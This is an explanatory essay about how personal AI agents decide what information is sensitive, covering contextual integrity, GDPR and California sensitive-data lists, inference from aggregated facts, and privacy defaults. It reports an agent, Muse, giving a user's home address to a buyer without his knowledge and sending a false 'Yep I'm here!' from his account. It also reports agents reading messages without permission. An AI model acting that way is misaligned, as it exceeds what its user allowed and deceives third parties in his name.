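# Who decides what counts as sensitive when a personal AI agent holds everything about you

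## What a personal agent holds and the decisions it makes with it

A personal agent is an AI system that holds or can access a person's data and acts for that person with some independence. It reads messages, files, accounts and past conversations, and uses what it finds to write emails, make bookings, and buy and sell things. To do this, it has to treat some facts about its user as fit to use or share and others as private. The user can specify in advance which facts are private, the model can estimate which are, or a company or law can set a default rule for users who haven't specified.

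All of these played a part in the sale of a second-hand keyboard in September 2026. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, had listed the keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he let Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched on 8 September, bargain with buyers. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported the case for the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. When Robb first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which already held his home address as the pickup address, he granted it "always allow" permissions. When a buyer made an offer and asked for the address, Muse accepted the offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the address without Robb's knowledge. He had thought the agent would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his address, whatever permissions he had granted.

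*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) takes the times of that evening from a screenshot of Muse's own report to Robb. The buyer reached the building at around 9:15pm and sent several messages, but nobody came down. At 9:27 Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized from Robb's account and offered to try another day. Robb learned of this late that night and told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first.

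Meta was sceptical at first. David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that when the company looked into similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there. The two accounts may not conflict. Robb later learned that Muse had been able to disclose his address because of the "always allow" permissions he granted when he connected the account, so it did not ask him again that night.

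This case involves a declaration, a default and an inference. Robb made the declaration by putting a pickup address in his profile and choosing "always allow". Meta set the default, which, according to the company, is that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes a separate agent, Sentinel, that helps keep Muse from doing anything online that the user has not approved. Muse made the inference that this buyer, at this price and on this evening, should have the address, since nobody had told it so. Meta has not published how the model reached that conclusion, but applying a standing permission to a particular message required some judgment.

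Each of these is reasonable enough alone. Sellers on Marketplace give buyers an address, and someone who picks "always allow" presumably wants fewer interruptions. But each depended on the others to settle what was sensitive. Robb relied on the default check, and if his later explanation is right, his own permission overrode it. The model therefore had an address, permission to act and no instruction to withhold anything.

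Nobody attacked the system, either. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta engineer Sheasha (2026) wrote that the design assumes the agent may be under attack. Muse runs in an isolated environment, never sees the user's real credentials, and reaches the outside world only through Sentinel, which it cannot override. These protections make sense against a hostile email or a poisoned web page. But the buyer's question and the answer were both ordinary, and a filter for unapproved actions will not block one that the user approved in advance.

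Muse made a different kind of mistake with another of Robb's items when it apparently suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that this was an error. The agent failed to follow an exact instruction, which is a reliability problem. The address is a harder case because Robb had never stated the relevant preference.

### What the agents of late 2026 can reach

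Muse gives each user a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud, which stores the user's data and the credentials for every service the user connects. Sheasha lists connectors to email, cars, homes, Instagram and Facebook, and Muse can write more connectors itself. Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) adds the calendar and a working payment card. Muse uses this access to fill in web forms, book travel and negotiate bills, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026) reported that Meta released Muse despite objections from staff, who said it had bypassed guardrails and exposed users' photos.

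Other companies sell similar agents. OpenAI's dots are "always on" helpers that connect to ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's X, went into beta in August 2026. Robb has been testing it since he disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

Users and companies sometimes disagree about what an agent can access. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from the Messages app, without his permission. A Meta spokesperson replied that the feature is opt-in and works only after a user turns on two separate settings. Aten said he had turned on neither. In early October, Apple announced new controls for macOS, saying that agents were accessing mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

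People hand over so much because it makes the agent more useful. An agent that sees only a calendar can find a free evening for dinner. If it also sees the inbox, it can see that a friend has already cancelled, and if it holds a payment card, it can book a table. Sheasha says that Muse is most useful when the user connects it to email and other systems. Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list, and told Grantham-Philips that both the help and the risk depend "on which keys you hand over".

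A user who connects an account gives the agent everything in it. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto gave the example of a credit card, where the agent gets the whole transaction history at once and takes it in within a second. Someone who connects a card to buy concert tickets also reveals their donations and their payments to a pharmacy or a lawyer. An inbox also contains messages from friends and family, who never agreed to share them with the agent. The user can withdraw access later, but Bagheri said there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. Because the user chooses only which accounts to connect, someone or something else has to decide how to treat the facts inside them.

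### Four decisions

Those decisions come at four points. Suppose a woman is looking for a new job and has told nobody at her office.

The agent first has to decide what to store. If a user pastes in a rejection letter and asks for help with a polite reply, the agent must then decide whether to add her job search to its memory, meaning what it keeps about her between sessions. She may well want it to, since otherwise she will have to explain herself again next week.

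A personal agent also decides what to conclude from the facts it stores. Suppose a user has never told her agent that she is looking for a job, but her calendar shows two appointments at a competitor's address and her card statement shows a new suit. If the agent infers a job search, it has produced information that was in none of her files and that she gave to nobody.

The agent also has to decide what to bring up in an answer. Say she is sharing her screen in a team meeting and asks the agent what she has on Thursday. A complete and truthful answer includes the interview, and her colleagues would read it even though the agent sent nothing to anyone. The problem can also arise without a question, because Muse volunteers suggestions.

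Finally, the agent decides what to share with others. For example, a colleague's agent might ask for a meeting on Thursday at three. The user's agent can reply only that she is busy, or it can also explain why.

She would probably let the agent store the fact that she is looking for a job but not pass it on, and whether she wants the interview brought up depends on who is looking at the screen. Labeling her job search either "sensitive" or "not sensitive" would therefore get at least one of these decisions wrong. Robb's case is similar. He didn't mind Muse knowing his address, which he had put in the profile himself, but he objected to a particular disclosure of it and to a false conclusion about where he was at 9:27pm.

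### The address as an information flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity fits this pattern well, and much of the research on privacy and AI models now starts from it. The theory defines privacy by whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting in which it occurs, rather than by secrecy or control over one's data. A doctor may describe a patient's symptoms to a specialist, but describing the same symptoms to the patient's employer violates their privacy.

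To say which flow one means, one has to fill in five parameters. Here they are for the keyboard sale.

| Parameter | Meaning | In Robb's case |
|---|---|---|
| Information type | The kind of information that moves | A home address |
| Subject | The person whom the information concerns | Robb |
| Sender | Whoever passes it on | Muse, writing from Robb's account |
| Recipient | Whoever receives it | A buyer whom Robb did not know |
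| Transmission principle | The conditions on which it moves | At the buyer's request, after Muse had agreed to a pickup, without Robb's knowledge |

The information type, subject and recipient are the same as in any Marketplace sale with a pickup. Sellers give strangers their home addresses this way every day, and few people find it scandalous. But the sender has changed, and the transmission principle has changed with it. A seller who types out the address himself approves sharing it by doing so. He has formed some view of the buyer from the messages and picked an hour when he will be at home. When an agent sends the address, it still arrives in the same chat from the same account, but nobody has made those judgments.

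The table also helps show what "always allow" did. The address went from Robb's profile to Muse, and later from Muse to the buyer. Robb plainly approved the first flow. He did not think he had approved the second, and "always allow" specifies neither a recipient nor a condition, the two parameters he turned out to care about. "Yep I'm here!" is a third flow with a different type of information, since it concerns whether anyone is home and went to a stranger who already had the address. The message was false, but Robb might have minded it just as much if it had been true.

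### Norms and preferences

Contextual integrity is a way of judging information flows by privacy norms, the expectations a group shares about which flows are acceptable. A privacy preference is what one person would accept, whether or not it matches the norm. The difference is small for many purposes but large for an agent that works for one person.

A buyer who has agreed to collect an item normally gets the seller's address. Robb lives in a building with security, and a seller in his position might not care much who turns up downstairs. He pointed out that things could have gone far worse if a stranger had arrived at the home of someone more vulnerable. A woman who has moved to get away from a violent partner would want her address kept from every buyer, however ordinary the sale. An agent that understood this norm perfectly and followed it would serve the first seller well but put the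 second in danger. Other people want less privacy than the norm gives them, and would happily have their agent tell any caller where they are.

The two also call for different evidence. A survey of many people can reveal a norm by showing where they agree about a flow, but it reveals little about a person who disagrees. For her, the agent needs evidence from what she has said or done.

Sometimes there is also no norm to learn. Sellers and buyers have had years to settle what they expect of each other, but Muse had been on the market for under three weeks when it gave out Robb's address. No settled norm established whether a seller who delegates the bargaining also delegates the decision to reveal where he lives. Robb assumed he had not delegated that decision, but the product acted as if he had. Nissenbaum's theory still helps here, because we can use it to ask whether a new flow of information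 serves the purposes of the setting as well as the old one did. In this case it served them rather badly, because the seller knew nothing about the pickup, and the buyer stood outside for twenty minutes and went home without a keyboard.

### Three deciders and two errors

Sensitivity is declared when the user specifies what is sensitive through settings, permissions, rules or a written statement. Robb's instruction never to agree to a pickup without checking is a good declaration, but it came a day late. It also does not cover an agent telling a buyer that its user is away until Sunday.

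Sensitivity is inferred when the model estimates it from general norms, the user's behaviour or the user's earlier decisions. A model that inferred sensitivity well would have guessed, without needing a rule about pickups, that a man who had never met this buyer would want to be asked before the buyer came to his home at night.

A default is the rule that applies when the user has chosen nothing. Companies, platforms and laws set defaults. One example is Meta's promise that Muse checks before sensitive actions, which covers giving out a home address only if somebody has already decided that doing so is sensitive. The law doesn't settle that, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to data about health and religion, among other kinds, but not to home addresses. Whoever sets the default also decides what the user can declare, as when Robb could choose "always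 allow" because Meta offered it.

Whichever of these three is most likely to be right about what a person minds may not be the one entitled to decide. For example, someone might think that a good model would predict Robb's wishes better than Robb's own settings do, and still think that Robb should make the final decision.

Whoever decides can go wrong in two ways. Over-disclosure is storing, using or sharing something the person would have wanted held back, as happened to Robb. Over-withholding is holding back something the person would have wanted stored, used or shared. If Robb had agreed to the sale and been waiting at home with the keyboard, an agent that refused to give the buyer his address would have been over-withholding. The same is true of an agent that didn't store a nut allergy because it concerns health, and then booked an unsuitable restaurant. Newspapers are much less likely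 to report over-withholding, because a failed sale is not very newsworthy, so a collection of press reports will make agents look more prone to over-disclosure than they are.

An agent that is unsure can also ask the user to decide, which is called escalation. One message to Robb that afternoon would have prevented the affair. But Robb used the agent to avoid bargaining, and if it asked him about every offer, he would be doing the bargaining himself.

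## What makes a piece of information sensitive

Whether a user, a model or a lawmaker decides which facts are sensitive, the decision requires some idea of what makes a fact sensitive. There are at least four accounts of this, and they often conflict.

- On the category account, information is sensitive if it belongs to a kind that someone has put on a list in advance, such as health or religion.
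- On the norm account, which is contextual integrity's, information is sensitive in a particular flow if that flow would break the norms of the setting.
- On the harm account, information is as sensitive as the harm it is likely to do. One takes each thing that could go wrong, multiplies its probability by how bad it would be, and adds up the results.
- On the boundary account, information is sensitive for a person if that person would object to the flow, whatever other people think of it.

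Three cases help show what makes information sensitive. Most customers give a courier their home address without a thought, but a woman with a stalker guards hers closely. A man with multiple sclerosis talks openly about his disability and writes a public blog about it. A husband is planning a surprise party for his wife on Saturday, and the two share a personal agent.

### What the lists contain

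The best-known list of sensitive data is in Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Organisations may not process the kinds of data it lists unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. California's list instead gives people a right to limit what businesses do with the data. According to the law firm Revision Legal, the state has added neural data to its list, meaning measurements of activity in a person's nervous system.

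| Kind of information | GDPR Article 9 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religious or philosophical beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Trade union membership | Yes | Yes |
| Health, sex life and sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone | Yes | Yes |
| Political opinions | Yes | No |
| Citizenship or immigration status | No | Yes |
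| Passport, social security and driver's license numbers | No | Yes |
| Account or card numbers together with the password or code | No | Yes |
| Precise geolocation | No | Yes |
| Contents of mail, email and text messages | No | Yes, unless the business is the intended recipient |
| Neural data | Not by name | Yes |

Both lists include traits for which people have often suffered discrimination. California's list also includes information that a thief or a stalker could use, but it leaves out political opinions.

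In California's definition of sensitive information, the entry on messages matters most for a personal agent because it covers a whole inbox regardless of content. A lunch invitation is sensitive if it arrives by email but ordinary if it is only in the calendar. Guidance from the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, treats purchase history as ordinary personal information, so a pharmacy receipt becomes sensitive when the pharmacy emails it to the customer.

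Neither list includes a home address. California's "precise geolocation" means data from a device, so it covers the location of a phone in someone's kitchen but not the address they typed into a profile. The category account therefore gives no special protection to either the courier's customer or the stalking victim. Adding addresses to the list would protect the victim, but an agent that followed the list strictly would then ask for permission to share the address for every parcel.

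Both lists include the man's disability as health data. But Article 9 lifts its ban for data that a person has manifestly made public, and his blog probably qualifies. California excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information. That exclusion began with government records, as a California Assembly analysis describes it, and now extends to what people publish themselves. *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), a California bill to change the law's exemptions, stalled in committee in August 2026. The category account therefore gives the man's disability either full protection or none. Full protection might make his agent hesitate to ask a hotel for a step-free room, while no protection could let it mention his illness to a prospective employer, although he wrote the blog for other people with the disease.

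The party isn't on any list, and neither is much of what agents learn about their users' inner lives, such as a fear of failing at work. But in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such psychological content in 52% of the ChatGPT memories they examined.

### Data that reveals a trait indirectly

Suppose a man's file names his husband but doesn't mention his sexual orientation. The Court of Justice of the EU had to decide whether such a file contains data about his sexual orientation in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided on 1 August 2022.

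The case came from Lithuania, where an anti-corruption law required public servants and the heads of bodies that received public money to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online. They included "name-specific data" about the person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A name is not a listed category of sensitive data, but anyone who reads the declaration can compare the two names and draw a conclusion about the person's sexual orientation.

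The Court held that publishing data likely to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing sensitive data. Article 9 protects data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" arguably requires a more direct link. The Court rejected that reading because, as the law firm Wiggin explains, the judges thought it would create different grades of sensitive data and would not fit the GDPR as a whole. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, the Court similarly treated customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying for somebody else.

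The European Commission nearly proposed a reversal. In November 2025, a draft leaked of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The draft would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly revealed" a listed trait, according to the IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. A statement like "I am Muslim" would have kept its protection, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic would have lost it, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. The Commission dropped the change before it published the proposal on 19 November. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that Anu Talus was "quite relieved". Talus chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

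The omnibus is still not law in December 2026, so the Court's rule stands. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data. It also allows some use of sensitive data, with safeguards, for training AI models and for biometric verification (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Final talks can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

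The package's proposed exception for developing and operating AI could still matter for personal agents. According to a note by the Council of the EU, the Commission's exception would apply only where an organisation does not aim to process sensitive data but ends up with some anyway. It might well cover an agent that comes across a diagnosis while searching an inbox for a flight number, but it seems much less likely to cover one that then saves the diagnosis to its memory for later use.

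### Three harmless facts

In the Lithuanian case, two names were enough to reveal something sensitive. Usually it takes more facts, and the problem of aggregation is that each of them may look harmless alone.

A woman's calendar, receipts and grocery orders can together suggest to her agent that she is pregnant. For example, the calendar might have an appointment with no description every fourth Tuesday, a pharmacy receipt might include folic acid, and she might have stopped ordering wine and soft cheese. Each of these alone could easily have another explanation, such as physiotherapy, mild anaemia or a new diet.

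We can use the standard method for combining evidence to estimate the odds that she is pregnant, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose 3% of women her age are pregnant at any time, so the starting odds are 3 to 97. Suppose also that a pregnant woman is six times as likely as another woman to have an appointment like this, ten times as likely to buy folic acid, and eight times as likely to change her diet in this way. We multiply the starting odds by the figure for each known fact. With all three facts, the odds are 3/97 × 6 × 10 × 8, or about 15 to 1.

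| What someone knows | Probability that she is pregnant |
|---|---|
| None of the three facts | 3% |
| Appointment only | 16% |
| Diet only | 20% |
| Receipt only | 24% |
| Appointment and diet | 60% |
| Appointment and receipt | 65% |
| Receipt and diet | 71% |
| All three | 94% |

The calculation assumes that the facts are independent apart from their link to pregnancy, which may not be true. Someone trying to get healthier might give up wine and start taking vitamins in the same week, which would make the combination weaker evidence of pregnancy. But a real agent would also have far more than three facts to go on.

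In the past, a person's appointments, prescriptions and grocery purchases were held separately by a calendar company, a pharmacy and a supermarket, and combining them took effort. A personal agent has them all in one place because the user connected the accounts, so it can always combine them, whether or not anyone asks it to.

The agent can also give away the woman's pregnancy without mentioning it. A colleague who shares her calendar may know about the appointments and may have noticed that she has stopped drinking at work dinners. From this, the colleague puts the chance that she is pregnant at 60%. If the agent forwards the pharmacy receipt with an expense claim, that estimate rises to 94%, although the agent has revealed only a purchase of vitamins. A stranger would learn much less from the same receipt. How much a fact reveals depends on what the recipient already knows, which the agent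 can only guess.

### Solove's case against lists

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks that problems like this are fatal to the category account. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, accepts that some situations deserve more protection than others. His objection is to picking them out by the type of data. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary data allows inferences about sensitive traits, and with large datasets and machine learning, most ordinary data does.
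2. Many privacy laws also treat data that allows such inferences as sensitive.
3. So under these laws nearly all personal data is arguably sensitive, and the category has no stable edge.
4. A law that protected only explicit statements would have a clearer edge, but anyone could get around it by using ordinary data as a proxy.
5. What makes data harmful is its use, which nobody can read off from the data itself.
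6. So the law should look at use, harm and risk, and protect people in proportion to them.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, at least in the EU after C-184/20. The legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier wants to keep Article 9 strong and attacked the leaked omnibus draft in Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025), but she also conceded that Article 9 is difficult to apply, because a few data points are enough to attribute a sensitive trait to somebody. She gives the example of a food delivery to a psychiatric hospital, which she thinks it makes little sense to treat in the same way as the health profiles that Meta or Google build of their users.

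The third step follows only if every inference counts, however weak. A spouse's name is strong evidence of sexual orientation, but buying oat milk is weak evidence of almost any trait. A court could count only inferences that are more likely right than wrong. In the pregnancy example, that rule would protect any two of the facts together but none of them alone. This would set a boundary, but a company would find it awkward to apply because it could no longer mark the receipt as sensitive or ordinary without checking what else it holds.

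Another possibility is for legal duties to begin when a company infers something sensitive. Solove cites Washington State's My Health My Data Act as a law that recognizes inferences. The Act covers health information that a company derives from other data to link it to a consumer. Under such a rule, a supermarket that sells folic acid has no duties until it uses the sale to work out who is pregnant. This goes partway towards Solove's view because it depends on what the company does with the data, but it still relies on a list of which conclusions matter.

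The main advantages of lists are that they are predictable and enforceable. A company can read Article 9 before it builds a product, and a regulator can apply it without proving that anybody was hurt.

The EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) summarizes a Norwegian case from October 2026. Xandr, an advertising company now owned by Microsoft, handled data about users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, in the automated auctions that decide which advert a user sees. The data included advertising IDs, IP addresses and the fact that these people were using Grindr. The Norwegian data protection authority ruled that this data concerned sexual orientation, so Xandr needed explicit consent. The consent it had relied on, which Grindr had collected, was invalid.

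Under a pure harm test, the authority would have had to estimate how much harm these auctions were likely to cause, and Xandr would have disputed the estimate. Harms from data are often hard to trace. A man who loses a job offer because an employer learned that he was gay may never find out why. The company that wants to use the data would also usually make the first estimate, and it has a strong incentive to make it low.

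Still, the case offers only modest support for lists. Enforcement came six years after the 2020 complaint. The inference was also very easy to draw, and a sensible harm test would probably have caught it too. Lists work well for clear cases, but Solove's objection is mostly about unclear ones, which make up much of what a personal agent handles. A legislator might reasonably keep a list for what companies may do with data, but an agent answering a particular email needs finer distinctions.

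### Harm, norms and the person's own boundary

For the home address, the harm account works much better than a list. If the courier's customer has no enemies, the expected harm from sharing it is close to zero. For the stalking victim, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that her former partner gets the address outweighs the inconvenience of collecting a parcel from a shop.

But under the harm account, the agent can only work out that her address is sensitive if it knows about the stalker. She may not have told it, and the fact that someone is stalking her is probably more private than her address.

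It also leads to an uncomfortable result for the man with multiple sclerosis. Employers do discriminate, so an agent that minimized expected harm might leave his blog out of a job application. But he may know the risk and want the blog included, because he is proud of it or would rather not work for people who mind. Hiding it for his own good would then be over-withholding.

The surprise party raises a different problem for the harm account, because the agent clearly shouldn't tell the wife even though nobody would suffer serious harm if she found out. Counting the couple's disappointment as a harm doesn't solve this. The annoyance of anyone whose wishes an agent ignores would then count too, and the harm account would no longer differ from the boundary account.

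The norm account easily explains the surprise party. The familiar rule is that the guests may know about it but the guest of honour may not until she walks through the door, even though the information is about her. No list of data types could express that rule. The account also covers the courier, who gets an address to deliver a parcel and should not pass it on.

Norms work less well for people who differ from the majority, such as a stalking victim who is selling something and must keep her address from the buyer. They are also too coarse for the man with the blog. By general norms, people tell a hotel about a disability when booking and don't bring up a colleague's illness with a client, but whether this man would like the client to know depends on his own preferences.

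The boundary account gets that right by definition. Hahn and Alva (2026) use something like it in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* when they warn that agents move information across contexts and may disclose more "than a user is willing to share". On this account, the stalking victim's address is sensitive because she would object to the buyer having it, and she doesn't have to justify her objection to anyone.

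Its weak point is the word "would". The pregnant woman may well agree to let her agent forward a pharmacy receipt with her expenses, because she has not thought about what her colleague already knows. If her boundary is whatever she accepts at that moment, then the receipt is not sensitive, which seems wrong. A more plausible test is what she would accept if she understood what the recipient could conclude. But then a person or model has to judge what she would accept, and might be mistaken or might decide that she wouldn't mind because that is convenient.

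If sensitive information is defined as what the user would object to sharing, the definition also needs to specify which user's objections count. When a couple shares an agent and the husband wants to keep a surprise party secret from his wife, there is no single user to consult. She hasn't said whether she would want to know, and she can't be asked without learning about the party. She may hate surprises. The norm of keeping surprise parties secret settles this case only because most couples would accept it.

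### A fact, a flow, or a flow for a particular person

These cases also show that sensitivity depends on more than the fact itself. The date of the party is the same fact whether it goes to the wife's sister or to the wife, but only telling the wife is a problem.

Perhaps sensitivity belongs to a flow of information. A defender of the norm account could argue that this view covers even the stalking victim. One of the five parameters of a flow is its subject, and there is surely a norm against giving out the address of someone with a stalker. If we describe the subject in enough detail, we can apply that norm and get the right answer.

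This works for her but not for everyone. Two men might have the same illness, job and client, but one talks about his illness over coffee while the other has told only his family. A norm based on their roles or the danger they face would treat them the same, even though they want different things. Most of us also accept a norm of respecting each other's wishes about such matters, and the norm account could include it. But to apply that norm, an agent has to find out what each man wants, so the norm account then relies on the boundary account.

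Whether information is sensitive seems to depend on whose information it is, who would receive it, and what the recipient already knows. Norms, harms and lists of sensitive categories are still useful as evidence of what a person would object to sharing. If an agent knows nothing about a user except that a message mentions an HIV test, it should guess that she would object to most people seeing it, because most people would. Passwords are the extreme case. Almost everyone would object to almost anyone else having theirs, so simply labeling passwords "sensitive" does no harm. But a label covers many possible recipients, and it becomes misleading when the person would object to some of them and not others.

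An agent therefore has to do more than sort facts into sensitive and not sensitive. For the party, it has to remember who is allowed to know and that the secret lasts only until Saturday evening. It also has to withhold information carefully. If the wife asks whether they are free on Saturday and the agent replies that it can't discuss Saturday, she will probably guess the secret.

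## Sensitivity set by defaults

Few people will ever tell an agent who may know what about them, so most will get its default rules.

Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a chatbot for exercises that won't hurt her hands. Under a protective default, the chatbot helps her but doesn't store the diagnosis unless she asks it to. Under a permissive default, it stores the diagnosis unless she objects. A company can also use a forced choice, where she must pick "remember" or "don't remember" before continuing.

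Defaults take no effort, so they can protect people who don't know there is anything to decide. But it matters who sets them, because many people who dislike a default don't change it, even though companies like to point out that they can.

### Why people keep the default

Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse showed in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002) that the design of a form can change whether people agree to be contacted. People who had just filled in an online health survey saw a tick box about future ones. For one group the box read "Notify me about more health surveys", so leaving it blank meant no further contact. For another it read "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", so leaving it blank meant agreeing to be contacted. About 48% of the first group agreed, compared with about 96% of the second. The two groups presumably had similar preferences, so for roughly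 half of these people the answer depended on how the box was worded.

The two boxes differ in both their wording and what happens if nobody touches them. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore varied the wording and the preselected answer separately, and included versions with no answer preselected. Both affected people's choices, and the effects added up. Even a forced choice may therefore not be neutral, because somebody still has to word the question.

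Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. The first is effort, which matters a lot when a setting is four menus deep but explains little when the alternative is one click away. The second is that people may take the default as advice, assuming that whoever set it knew what most users need. The third is that the default becomes the reference point. Someone whose diagnosis starts unrecorded thinks about the privacy she would lose by recording it, while someone whose diagnosis starts recorded thinks about the convenience she would lose by removing it, and losses tend to weigh more than gains. Similarly, people offered a swap between a more private gift card and a more valuable one tended to keep whichever they already had. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 default studies and found stronger effects where the default worked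 as advice or as a reference point.

The reason a user leaves a setting untouched affects what we can infer from it. If she was avoiding effort, we can infer almost nothing about what she wants. If she took the default as advice, she was trusting the company to have chosen well for her. If the default shaped her preference, she may have had no settled view beforehand. The company cannot treat her silence as agreement in any of these cases.

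Apple's App Tracking Transparency is a much larger, real-world case. Until April 2021, an iPhone app could read an advertising identifier, a number that lets companies follow one phone from app to app, unless the owner had changed a setting to limit this. Most hadn't. Apple then required apps to ask permission before tracking people, through a prompt with two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry found that about 4% of American users and about 12% of users worldwide allowed tracking. Later counts were higher, and they vary depending on whether they include people who never saw a prompt.

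Apple changed the starting point, the wording and the visibility of the choice all at once, so their effects can't be separated, and the word "track" has negative connotations. Still, it seems unlikely that most people who left tracking on under the old setting wanted it.

A protective default can also serve the interests of the company that sets it. Apple sells advertising, and its rivals complained that its app-tracking prompt hurt them more than it hurt Apple. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million. The authority accepted the aim of protecting personal data but ruled that Apple's method was neither necessary nor proportionate.

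### Defaults on access

Apple is now doing something similar for agents. Full Disk Access is a Mac permission that lets an app read nearly everything on the machine, and Apple says it exists because backup apps need it. On 2 October 2026, Apple promised that users would be able to grant "this extraordinary level of access" only "with very explicit user action" (quoted in Moren, 2026, *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*).

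Some developers objected that Full Disk Access was all-or-nothing. Michael Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, explained that his spam filter needs to read a user's mail but not their iMessages or browser history, yet it had to request access to all of them. The user also could not see afterwards what an app had done with the permission, which may be why the dispute over Muse and Jason Aten's messages was so hard to settle. A developer whom Tsai quotes is sure that Aten, despite his denial, had granted the access himself.

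Apple added new controls for Full Disk Access to a test version of macOS 27.3 in November. When an app requests this access, the dialog now defaults to choosing particular folders, according to Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*. To grant full access, the user must choose "Bypass System Protections", click "OK" beside three red warnings, and then click another red button. Heer thinks this makes the apps requesting access look like malware.

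*Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that users can also make an app ask every time it needs access. Another change puts a reminder in the menu bar whenever one app uses system-level control over another. Early testers found no way to dismiss it, and one called it "super annoying", especially for apps that already had permission.

Apple allows both narrow and broad access, but it has made the narrow grant easy and the broad one tedious and alarming, so both the effort and the implied advice favor privacy. That seems a sensible use of a default, since someone who really wants an agent to read the whole disk can still allow it. A spam filter also no longer needs access to everything to read the mail.

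The new controls have two gaps, though. Existing permissions remain valid, so a Mac owner who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September can go on sharing everything without seeing the new dialog, and because people tend to keep defaults, many probably will. The controls also apply only to whole folders. An agent with access to the mail can read both the lunch invitation and the pharmacy receipt, and Apple's dialog doesn't control which of them it remembers or repeats.

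More dialogs may also wear people out. Moren says he grew more careful as Apple's controls became more detailed, and he now refuses any permission he doesn't understand. But he admits he is hardly the average user.

Google set a protective default for Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant draw on a person's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. The feature launched in the United States on 14 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026). "Connecting your apps is off by default", Google said, as quoted in Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. The article's writer left it off but kept getting prompts to turn it on. Repeated prompts weaken a protective default, because accepting any one of them turns the feature on.

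### Defaults on memory

OpenAI, by contrast, turned memory on by default when it launched the feature for ChatGPT in February 2024, Quartz reported at the time. In April 2025, it also made ChatGPT draw on all past conversations by default, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI made an exception to these defaults to protect sensitive information.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), set out the exception. In September 2026, it was still in *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page about an end-of-year feature, but it is missing from the October version of the main help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) covers people who connect their medical records, to whom the exception would matter a great deal.

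| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI's launch announcement | OpenAI is taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user asks |
| January 2026 | Memory FAQ, as recorded by Dash and colleagues | ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information proactively, unless the user asks |
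| September 2026 | OpenAI's year-end help page | ChatGPT is "trained not to proactively remember sensitive information, such as health details", unless the user asks |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's main memory page | "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT" |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's health notice | With memory on, chats that use connected health accounts "can create memories to personalize future chats" |

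The first three versions describe how ChatGPT should behave, while the October version describes what may happen and advises users to review their settings or use a temporary chat, which leaves prevention to them. A user who reads only the main page no longer finds a promise to hold OpenAI to, though this doesn't prove that the company has changed how it trains the model.

A woman who connects her medical records to ChatGPT to understand a blood test has not asked for the result to be available when she wants help with a cover letter. OpenAI could reply that she asked ChatGPT to use the records when she connected them, which is partly right, because she did want it to use them for the blood test.

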